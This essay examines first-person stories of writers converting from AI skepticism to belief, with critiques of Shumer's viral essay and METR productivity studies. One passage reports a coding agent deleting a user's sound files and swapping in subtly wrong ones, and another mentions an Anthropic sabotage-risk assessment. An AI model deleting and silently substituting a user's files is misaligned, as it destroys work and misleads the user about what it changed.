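# From Skeptic to Believer: Stories of Changed Minds in Writing About AI

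## What is a skeptic-turned-believer story about AI?

A skeptic-turned-believer story about AI is a first-person account in which a writer says they used to doubt some strong claim about artificial intelligence and now accept it. It is a kind of conversion narrative, a first-person account of giving up one belief for another, usually an incompatible one. People have long told such stories about religion and politics. The AI version appears in newspaper columns, newsletters, blog posts and interviews. Kevin Roose's 2025 column in the New York Times is one of the better-known examples.

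The writer usually changes their mind about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI will exist. AGI is an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, though definitions vary, mostly over how many tasks the system must manage and how skilled a person it must match. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either could exist without the other, since a collection of cheap, narrow systems might transform the economy without any of them being an AGI, and an AGI too expensive to run would change very little. Here, a skeptic doubts that transformative AI is near, and a believer thinks it is.

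The words "skeptic" and "believer" suggest a switch from one category to another. Many changes of mind are probably easier to describe with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose someone's credence that AGI will arrive within five years goes from 5% to 30%. That is a sixfold increase, but they still think AGI probably won't arrive in that time. It is unclear whether they count as a convert. A writer who wants a good story will be tempted to say they do, because "I doubted it and now I believe" reads better than "I thought it very unlikely and now think it fairly unlikely".

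### The usual parts

The stories tend to run in the same order:

1. The writer recalls an earlier doubt about AI.
2. They show that the doubt was serious, by giving the reasons they had for it or by pointing to what they published at the time.
3. Something triggers a change, such as a new model, a conversation or another person's essay.
4. They resist, and look for a reason why the new evidence doesn't apply to them or doesn't mean what it seems to mean.
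5. The resistance fails and a new conviction replaces the doubt.
6. They turn to readers, who presumably stand where the writer used to stand, and urge them to pay attention or prepare.

Few writers give all six parts equal space, and many open with the warning, then go back to the doubt. Only the doubt, the trigger and the new conviction are necessary.

Someone can argue for near-term AGI by setting out the evidence, without mentioning their own past views. In a skeptic-turned-believer story, the author adds that they were once a skeptic and that this evidence was enough to change their mind.

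### A short specimen

Howard Kurtz (2026) fits the whole sequence into *AI out of control*, a short opinion column that Fox News published on 16 February. Kurtz, a media analyst and former host of the network's programme MediaBuzz, begins by warning readers to be afraid. He then says that he reads a piece that "completely changes my view" of an issue only "once in a blue moon".

Next he describes his earlier doubt. He had looked on AI with "concern, skepticism and bemusement" because chatbots got math problems wrong and stated falsehoods. He had also assumed that any job losses would fall mainly on Silicon Valley, and he noted that planes hadn't finished off trains and buses, though the horse-and-buggy business did go under. These reasons, and his remark that he rarely changes his mind, serve as his proof that the doubt was real. Evidence outside the story supports this too. Four months earlier,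 Kurtz (2025) had made the same horse-and-buggy comparison in *Apocalypse Now* and concluded that society had somehow adapted to each new technology.

His trigger is Matt Shumer's essay *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), though he calls Shumer "Shuman" throughout. He quotes Shumer's account of leaving an AI system alone for four hours and coming back to finished work. At first he thinks he'll be all right, because no bot could talk about the news with his verve. But he soon remembers that news organizations increasingly rely on AI, and that an AI singer, Xania Monet, has a multimillion-dollar recording deal. As a counterpoint, he cites Noah Rothman of National Review, who argues that growing industries will still need human staff and may keep many of the workers whom AI displaces.

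Kurtz announces that an article completely changed his view, yet he ends with "I'm agnostic at this point", apart from expecting a wild ride. His appeal to the reader is also mild. He says that nobody can claim they weren't warned, and that perhaps AI will give everyone a three-day week. On a charitable reading, his confidence that there will be large job losses beyond the tech industry rose from low to moderate, which is a real change of mind but much smaller than the one he announced at the start.

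### The essay that moved him

Shumer was 26 and ran OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing tool, when he posted the roughly 5,000-word essay on X on 10 February 2026. Fortune ran a shorter version the next day, titled *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He opens with February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and almost everyone else was making normal plans. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

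His main evidence is his own work. He describes an app in plain English and walks away. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and fixes any shortcomings before delivering a product that is "usually perfect". He predicts that what happened to programmers will soon happen in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other desk work, within one to five years by the estimates of the people building the systems. Workers displaced by earlier automation could move into other jobs, he argues, but AI is a "general substitute for cognitive work" and will be improving at whatever people retrain for.

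The longer version adds two pieces of evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured growth in the length of task that AI can complete alone, and Shumer puts the doubling time at roughly four to seven months. Shumer also relays OpenAI's statement that its new coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, is the first model "instrumental in creating itself". In much of the rest, Shumer advises readers to pay for the best model, spend an hour a day experimenting with it, build up savings and rethink what they tell their children about careers.

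It is hard to know how many people read the whole post. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* gave an early count of 33 million views on X. Two days after publication, the magazine site Intelligencer put the count at 73 million but called X's metrics "not-always-reliable", in an interview with Shumer available as QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a reported figure of more than 80 million. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, Om Malik (2026) was sure that very few of those people finished it, and he needed a dozen attempts himself.

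Many critics objected that Shumer generalises from his own experience. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, calls the evidence "almost entirely personal". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), goes into more detail in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He points out that Shumer offers no data on how often the latest systems write complex apps without errors. METR's trend doesn't fill that gap, because its headline measure requires only a 50% success rate on coding tasks, which Shumer doesn't mention. Other users had rougher experiences. The journalist Kelsey Piper found Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted sound files she had permission to use and replaced them with subtly wrong ones. Still, Marcus grants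 that something had changed in recent months and that users could now let the systems run on their own more. The dispute is mostly about how often other people will have a week like the one Shumer describes, not whether he had it.

Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, disputes the generalisation from coding to other knowledge work. Bad code often fails to compile, and programmers can run automatic tests on the rest. Those checks let companies leave coding agents unattended and let AI developers train coding models at scale, because the training needs a quick signal of success. Fields such as law have no equivalent checks. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, models had already matched human experts in many fields, but the experts agreed with one another about the quality of the outputs only about 71% of the time,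 and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Kahn concludes that an automatic check in such fields might be wrong in a third of cases, more than most companies could tolerate. That inference is a little hasty, since two graders can disagree about acceptable work and the automated grader was nearly as consistent as the experts, but his wider point about missing tests still holds. He adds that large firms in regulated industries often can't give an agent access to the data and tools it would need.

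The other big objection concerned money. Mediaite quotes Jeffrey Bilbro, an editor at the website Front Porch Republic, who accused Shumer of having a "vested interest in spreading AI hype". Shumer's company sells AI products, he invests in others, and in the essay he invites readers to follow his X account for advice on which model to use. He has also overclaimed before. In 2024 he announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source AI model, but independent researchers could not replicate its results. He apologised and, according to Malik, said he "got ahead of himself".

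In fairness to Shumer, he discloses his startup and his investing near the top of the essay, and Malik observes that the critics are also selling things, whether a book, a newsletter or a reputation. But disclosure doesn't replace evidence, and a reader who knows about Reflection 70B has good reason to want more than Shumer's word that the apps come out nearly perfect.

Shumer's other replies are softer than the essay. He told Intelligencer's interviewer that he wrote it for his parents and that AI's effects may not reach people within a year. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M view AI essay* (2026) reports him saying of law, his father's profession, that AI can do a junior associate's drafting and review but won't argue cases in court for years. Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him* quotes him as saying that people deserve a warning "even if there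 is a 20% chance" of his forecast coming true. He was arguing that even a low probability of a very disruptive event justifies preparing for it, not giving 20% as his own estimate. That is quite a good argument, but it differs from the essay's, where he tells readers that he knows this is real and that the debate over whether AI has hit a wall is over. Someone persuaded by the essay could easily become far more confident in his forecast than they need to be to follow his advice.

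### Confessing to silence instead of doubt

Kurtz tells a conversion story. Shumer, whose essay prompted it, doesn't quite tell one, because he never says he doubted AI. He has spent six years building an AI company and describes himself as an early adopter. He does confess to giving friends and family the "polite, cocktail-party version" of what he thinks, for fear of sounding mad. Haley Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, aptly calls this a "whistle-blower's tone".

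The difference affects what a reader learns. A doubter's change of mind is informative because the evidence had to overcome a leaning the other way. Shumer, as an AI founder, was always likely to think well of AI, so his starting point offers no such check. He relies instead on his closeness to the industry and the apparent awkwardness of speaking out. His belief did grow somewhat stronger. The blog post *AI and taste* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that GPT-5.3 Codex "shook me the most" because it showed something like judgment.

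The essay still has the earlier doubt, resistance and trigger of a skeptic's story, but the skeptic is the reader rather than Shumer. He addresses people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and were unimpressed, and tells them "you were right" about those versions. He describes a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, and then a managing partner at a large firm who uses it for hours every day. He urges readers to buy the current model, give it their real work and see for themselves.

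Kurtz took the role of the converted skeptic. Reading about the new models was enough to persuade him, and he mentions no session with them. *AI and taste* had guessed that Shumer's essay wouldn't convince firm AI skeptics, so perhaps Kurtz's doubt had never been very firm. He thought the essay's measured tone added to Shumer's credibility, whereas Kahn called the tone breathless and the result fearmongering.

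### Four beliefs that a conversion may concern

"I changed my mind about AI" can refer to at least four different beliefs:

- AI is useful, in that it saves people time on real tasks or lets them do things they couldn't do before.
- AI will replace much work, so that employers hand over to it a large share of what their staff now do.
- AGI is near.
- AI may be catastrophic, through misuse or because people lose control of it.

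Many people hold some of these views and reject others. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI "snake oil", told Fortune that knowledge workers can already use AI to do research, analyse data and build software, and that he considers it potentially transformative. Kahn predicted in a book that AI would massively transform knowledge work by 2029. He still expects that, but rejects the idea of full automation at Shumer's pace. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, agree that the technology is transforming things and think this is mostly wonderful news. They object that the comparison with Covid spreads fear and pushes legislators to clamp down.

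The logical links between the four beliefs are fairly weak. AI has to be useful to replace much work, but it can be very useful and still replace little if an expert has to check every output. Near-term AGI would make wide replacement more likely, but a set of narrower systems could also bring it about. AGI wouldn't necessarily lead to catastrophe, and a narrower system might be enough to cause one by helping someone make a pathogen. Evidence for one belief is therefore not strong evidence for another without an additional argument.

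Shumer's essay tends to omit those arguments. His direct evidence is that AI builds his apps, which supports the belief that AI is useful, at least to people who make software. He extends this to jobs in general by claiming that AI is a general substitute for thinking, a step Kahn disputes. Some readers went further. A Vox article, excerpted in Ground News' *An AI Founder's Viral 5,000 Word Post*, interpreted the essay as saying that AI already is such a substitute, that it now helps build better versions of itself, and that systems that rival most human expertise could follow. This interpretation comes close to claiming that AGI is near.

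Kurtz changes the self-building claim again. OpenAI said its model was "instrumental in creating itself", meaning that the company's staff used it while they were developing it. Kurtz's Fox News column says AI "can now code well enough to reproduce itself". OpenAI's description fits a very good programming tool, but Kurtz's sounds like a system that could carry on without its makers. Shumer's week of building apps gives no evidence either way about whether such a system exists.

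Kurtz's column links job losses to catastrophe only by placing the two topics close together. Shortly after the forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, the column quotes an Anthropic report on whether its Claude Opus model might sabotage the company's operations and so raise the risk of "catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic's answer was reassuring, as it did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals". But the question has little to do with employment, and it appears in a column that opens by telling people to be very afraid, under a headline about AI out of control.

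Kurtz already worried about catastrophe before he read Shumer. In his October column, he quoted the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's fear that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen, and he compared the technology to Frankenstein's monster, but he was fairly relaxed about jobs. By February he had changed his view of jobs outside Silicon Valley, mainly because one founder reported that AI had built his apps well.

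## What do these writers say changed their minds?

Writers who change their minds about AI usually say why. Fergus Finlay, in his Irish Examiner column *A tentative dip into AI has scared the life out of me*, describes asking a chatbot some questions. The computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that an AI system had solved a problem he was working on. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, gave an argument about how machines learn. Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose, both of the New York Times, relied heavily on what people in and around the industry were telling them.

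| Writer | Date | Earlier view | Trigger | New view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Doubted that AI would outstrip human intelligence | A comparison of digital and biological learning | AI will become much more intelligent than people |
| Ezra Klein | March 2025 | Addresses his listeners' doubts, not his own | Warnings from people in AI labs and government | We are on the cusp of an era unlike any before |
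| Kevin Roose | March 2025 | "Used to scoff" | Alarm among insiders, and better models | Some company will claim to have AGI very soon, probably in 2026 or 2027 |
| Donald Knuth | February 2026 | Had caught ChatGPT making things up | Claude solved an open problem of his | He will have to revise his opinions "one of these days" |
| Fergus Finlay | August 2026 | Thought it "a bit unethical" to use AI for a column | A chatbot's answers about AI | Frightened |

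Hinton, Roose and Knuth best fit the description of a skeptic. Finlay begins with a moral reservation about using AI, which someone can have while still thinking AI is powerful.

### Trying it for themselves

Finlay confesses that he asked an AI chatbot for information about AI and that everything it told him terrified him. His worry seems to be at least partly about money, since the standfirst calls worldwide investment in AI "mind-boggling" and the photograph recalls the Wall Street Crash of 1929.

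Finlay changed his mind after a chatbot's answers about AI scared him. This was closer to reading a worrying article than to testing the technology, because a chatbot can repeat alarming claims whether or not they are true. It would have been just as capable if its answers had been soothing. To learn about its abilities from the session, he would have had to check whether the answers were right.

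Deccan Herald's *AI Control* is a joking version of the same confession. The narrator used to assume that AI would "pass without affecting me" and now fights his car's lane assistant and software that finishes his sentences. He has at least learned how far AI has entered his own life, which is something experience can teach.

More often, first-hand use means watching the software do one's own work. Shumer's account of his apps is an extreme case. Roose's column, which also appeared in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, gives a milder one. He uses AI to prepare for interviews, summarise research papers and build small apps for his admin, and he says none of this was possible a few years earlier. He finds it implausible that anyone who regularly uses these systems for serious work could think AI had plateaued.

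That is a reasonable conclusion to draw from use, since someone who tried a chatbot in 2022 and again in 2025 can compare the two directly. The time AI saves is much harder to judge, because it depends on how long the same task would have taken without AI, and people normally do a task only once.

METR, the organisation whose task-length trend Shumer cites, tested how well people judge this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 jobs, the researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The jobs took about two hours each.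 When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers calculated the change in completion time as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Beforehand, the programmers forecast −24%. After the study, they estimated −20%. The measured figure was +19%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, believed afterwards that they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Outside experts were even further off: economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. The raw difference in times was larger still, at 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder and the 19% figure corrects for that.

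The programmers were fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longer, but they misjudged how AI changed those times. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

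This result doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, so they had little to look up, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which gave the AI a lot to get wrong. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Shumer's apps are new projects, so he may well have saved as much time as he thinks. But the trial shows that experienced people can use a tool for dozens of hours and still be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

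The measured slowdown is also out of date. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this experiment ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks done with AI took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no change.

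These figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the jobs that forbade AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase.

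One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Remarks like this are good evidence that people like the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools make them faster. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI was slowing the group down.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them for the first time. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard for their data. It would have taken ages by hand, but it doesn't matter much to the project, and without AI the researcher would have skipped it. I suspect quite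 a few of the personal apps in conversion stories belong in this category.

There are other signs that people overestimate their gains from AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample is also skewed, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

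The newest measurement compares two AI models, so no one had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how either model compares with no AI, but it does support Roose's view that the tools keep getting better.

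Someone who says in late 2026 that AI speeds up their work is probably right, but could be badly wrong about how much. If they also say that AGI is near, they are assuming AI will keep improving at the same rate, which they can't learn from a week of using the tools.

### Being matched in one's own field

Knuth wrote *The Art of Computer Programming* and created TeX, a typesetting system widely used by mathematicians. In April 2023 he gave ChatGPT a 20-question exam. According to *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, a post on cusy's company blog, ChatGPT made up the chapter structure of a Leon Uris novel, and Knuth concluded that this was "studying the task of how to fake it".

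Almost three years later, Knuth wrote a note called "Claude's Cycles". A footnote in the journal of the TeX Users Group dates it to 28 February 2026 and its last revision to 16 March. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces the opening, in which Knuth begins "Shock! Shock!" and explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier, had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He says it seems he'll have to "revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days", and calls the result a joy and a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving".

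This is a cheerful but fairly small concession. Knuth puts "generative AI" in quotation marks and leaves revising his opinion for some later date. He says nothing in the passage about AGI, jobs or how soon anything will happen, so it isn't evidence that he now believes in near-term AGI.

His evidence for the claim he does make is unusually good. He had spent weeks on the problem, so he knew how hard it was. It was an open problem, so Claude is unlikely to have copied a published answer. Other mathematicians can also check a solution regardless of who or what produced it, which they couldn't do with a feeling of having saved time.

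This one success, however brilliant, doesn't show how often Claude fails on comparable problems or that it can work without supervision. Knuth recorded that the session was messy. According to cusy, it needed restarts after random errors, and Claude had to be reminded repeatedly to document its progress. After finding its solution, Claude tried another path, "seemed to get stuck" and in the end couldn't run its own program properly.

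Klein asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the internet and writes long reports, for a report on the tension between the Madisonian constitution and polarised national parties. He judged the result "at least the median" of what teams he had worked with could produce within days. He has read many such reports, which gives his opinion some weight, but others can't check a report line by line as they can a proof. Max Read, a journalist and tech critic, quotes Arvind Narayanan's warning that people are "wowed" by the report format and underestimate how hard it is to fact-check a ten-page paper. Read also noticed that Klein's example was about a machine replacing people who work for him, not Klein himself.

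More generally, experts can judge how good a machine is at their own subject, but that doesn't tell them how hard the subject is for machines compared with everything else people do. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but computers still couldn't do most things a child can do. Being matched by a machine probably seems more significant to experts than it is, because people tend to regard what they spent decades learning as a good test of intelligence.

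### An argument about how machines learn

Hinton's change of mind became public in May 2023, when he resigned from Google after ten years. As Taylor (2023) reports in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to that point and would be much more intelligent in the future. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter announced a similar change of mind that year.

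Hinton told the BBC that he changed his mind because copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer can make many identical copies of the network and train each one on different material, which produces different changes to each copy's weights. Because the copies started out identical, a change that is useful in one makes sense in the others, so the developer can combine the changes and apply them to every copy.

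People can't transfer a skill by copying the strengths of the connections between their neurons, because no two brains are connected the same way. A teacher has to explain or demonstrate the skill, and the student learns it slowly and incompletely. Hinton compares copies of a digital model to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned. He thinks this sharing is how a chatbot can know so much more than any one person.

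Readers can assess this argument without relying on Hinton's feelings or his access to secret systems. The premise about copying is true, and it explains how a machine could take in far more than a human could read in many lifetimes.

But the argument is mainly about how much a system can know, and Hinton's conclusion is about intelligence. He recognised the difference. He said GPT-4 eclipsed a person in general knowledge "by a long way" but was not as good at reasoning, and that, as far as he could tell, chatbots weren't yet more intelligent than people. His case that machines would surpass people at reasoning too relied on the rate of progress, which he expected to continue. A critic could also reply that children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, so the machines may have to share what they learn across thousands of copies just to keep up. And the copies that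 talk to the public don't normally share what they learn in each conversation, because companies usually fix a model's weights before release.

This argument is also a little odd as an explanation of a *sudden* switch, because engineers could copy weights between computers long before 2023, and Hinton knew that. Something else must have made the old fact seem more important. Most likely it was the performance of systems like GPT-4, which suggested that the method these copies use to learn was better than he had thought. If so, an argument and an observation together changed his mind, and a reader who accepts only the argument has less reason to switch than he did.

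The argument doesn't supply a date either. It could be entirely correct whether machines overtake people in five years or in fifty.

### What the insiders were saying

In March 2025 Klein introduced an interview with Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's former AI adviser. CJR's *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview with Read, quotes Klein as saying that "person after person" from AI labs and government had been coming to him to say "It's really about to happen". They expected AGI within two to three years. Klein told listeners who doubted this that they needed to question their view.

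Roose's column came out shortly afterwards. He thought the people closest to the technology tended to be the most worried about how fast it was improving. He contrasted this with 2010, when nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning him that their apps could cause chaos. He quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put AGI three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said that in a year or two very large numbers of AI systems would be much smarter than humans at almost everything.

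Roose anticipated the objection that AI executives profit from hype. He answered that one could ignore everyone with a stake and still find enough credible people with short timelines, such as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Buchanan. This helps, but the list of names suggests more independent evidence than there is. Buchanan is also Klein's guest, Roose cites Klein's verdict on Deep Research, and Hinton's reasons are the ones about copying. Someone who reads both columns could easily count the same people twice.

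Roose also cited progress on AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition maths problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9%, and its o1 model, released several months later, scored 74%. He thinks institutions should start preparing even if the insiders are wrong about dates and AGI doesn't arrive until 2036, since most of the preparations, such as better cybersecurity, are worthwhile anyway.

Read objected to using insiders as a guide to progress because they "have been whispering stuff like this for years". He argued that by now even the smartest people in the industry had little credibility on timelines. That objection holds for predictions made in 2023 that AI would transform the economy within two years, which were wrong. But predictions that the next models would be much better were mostly right, and Read agrees that the output had become much more reliable since 2022.

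Read also doubted that the insiders were all predicting the same thing. "AGI" might mean a superintelligence, a computer that does office work, or a very good new chatbot. He cites a report in The Information that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. In the CJR interview, he added that journalists who repeat the claim that AGI is about to happen help AI companies raise money.

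Read used AI himself for transcription and for finding words on the tip of his tongue, so he was not a hardline skeptic about the tools. But he said that he and others might be "fooling themselves" about how much time they were saving. Four months later, METR published a trial that supported his suspicion.

The best reply to Read, which Roose makes, is that insiders see systems before the public does. In November 2026, outsiders got some evidence about how much this early access matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation in which Anthropic showed METR data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with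 a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure because it included data from unreleased models. So the staff did know something that outsiders didn't, which pointed towards faster progress and raised the estimate modestly.

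The finding is also less certain than a single number makes it seem. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

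Early access to AI systems doesn't make people good at judging their effects. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the company as a whole had sped up about twofold. The two figures measure different things, since making one researcher faster doesn't make the whole company faster by as much. But Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence anyway, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers. A journalist who relies on how insiders feel about their tools will run into the same problem as the programmers in the 2025 trial.

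The head start is also short compared with the forecasts. Someone who uses a model three months before its release knows a lot about the next three months. To say that AGI will arrive in two or three years, they have to extrapolate, much like an outsider with slightly older data. Klein's and Roose's sources were also talking in early 2025, during the slower period (March 2024 to October 2025) that METR used as its baseline. The later acceleration fits what the sources expected, but they can't have been seeing it yet.

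METR's report seems to have changed some minds. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly. He wondered why the others had needed the report when people inside the labs had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew was alarming.

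One answer is that insiders would have given the same warnings if they were merely excited, or wanted investors to be. METR had less reason to exaggerate and looked at the data, so its confirmation added evidence that the warnings didn't provide. People who waited for it weren't necessarily slow, though anyone who had given the insiders' warnings no weight should probably have given them some.

Hearing from people they trust doesn't change every writer's mind. In *AI Fence Sitting*, subtitled "Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution", Llewellyn (2026) says he knows intelligent, well-informed people who find AI "incredibly useful". He remains undecided, even though he was an early adopter of new technology until a couple of years ago and thinks the founders of the field were right that machines would one day understand natural language.

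## Why does a confession of earlier doubt persuade readers?

Roose could have argued that AGI is near without telling readers that he used to scoff at the idea. He would still have had the same evidence from insiders' forecasts, maths scores and his own use of the tools. Kurtz could likewise have summarised Shumer's essay without describing his earlier bemusement. Writers presumably include their doubt because they expect it to help persuade readers. Researchers have several explanations of how it might help, and some have run experiments with stories about telepathy, genetically modified crops and vaccines.

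### What the confession does in a text

In 1984 Gail Jefferson, who studied everyday talk, described a format that speakers use when they report something extraordinary: "At first I thought... but then I realized". Someone might say that at first they thought a bang was a car backfiring, but then they realized it was a gun. Mentioning the mistaken first thought shows that the speaker began with the ordinary explanation, as most people would, and isn't someone who takes every bang for a gunshot, though it adds no evidence about the gun itself.

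Robin Wooffitt (1992) found a related format, "I was just doing x... when y", in accounts of apparently paranormal events. For example, a man might say he was just doing the washing-up when a figure appeared in the doorway. Wooffitt argued that the format helps speakers come across as competent, normal people to a listener who may doubt them. Jonathan Potter (1996) treated a claim of earlier skepticism as a case of stake inoculation, wording that heads off the suspicion that a speaker wanted to reach their conclusion. The claim implies that the facts were strong enough to overcome the speaker's skepticism.

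Lamont (2007), in *Paranormal Belief and the Avowal of Prior Scepticism*, builds on all three but thinks the paranormal case needs something more. His main example is Uri Geller, who became famous for bending spoons by rubbing them. Geller's critics agree that he bent the spoons but dispute how he did it. A witness who only reports a bent spoon therefore has little to defend, but one who says that Geller has psychic powers can expect accusations of gullibility or wishful thinking. Saying "I was a skeptic" helps with both charges, because the witness claims both the critical thinking that people associate with skeptics and the open-mindedness to change their mind.

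Disputes about AI are often over what an event implies. Few people doubt that Klein received a competent report from Deep Research, or that Shumer came back to a working app, but critics doubt the conclusions drawn from these events about jobs or AGI. A writer who draws such conclusions has to defend their judgement as well as their honesty, and describing their earlier doubt is one way to do so.

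Lamont examines a biography of Geller by the journalist Jonathan Margolis. In the introduction, Margolis says readers are entitled to know that he started with "considerable skepticism". He lists earlier articles in which he doubted the paranormal and hopes they show that he has a "decently jaundiced eye". By the end of the book, he finds the evidence for Geller "utterly compelling".

A biographer who admits to starting with a jaundiced eye is admitting a prejudice, which normally gives readers a reason to distrust him. The admission helps Margolis because he changed his mind about Geller. If he had concluded that Geller was a fraud, it would have given Geller's supporters a reason to ignore the book. Similarly, a columnist who has always scoffed at AI gains nothing by stressing their early scorn.

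Some of the reviewers then used the device themselves. One in the Sunday Telegraph approached the biography with "extreme scepticism" but was "now a convert—well, almost". Lamont observes that this reviewer had no strange event to report and had only read a book. Kurtz's column ends with a similar hedge, and he too was responding only to something he had read.

Confessions of earlier doubt are much older than Geller. Lamont quotes a prominent spiritualist of 1877 who came to believe "in spite of a bitterly opposed state of mind", and many of the spiritualists the London Dialectical Society interviewed in 1869 told similar stories. Lamont also finds former doubters in advertisements for pyramid schemes and cleaning products.

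Lamont's evidence that the confession is effective is that people use it often and that reviewers and psychics bother to repeat it. This is suggestive, but people can keep using a technique for centuries even if it doesn't work. He doesn't claim that the confessions are false, and a true one can serve the same purpose.

### The debunker who once believed

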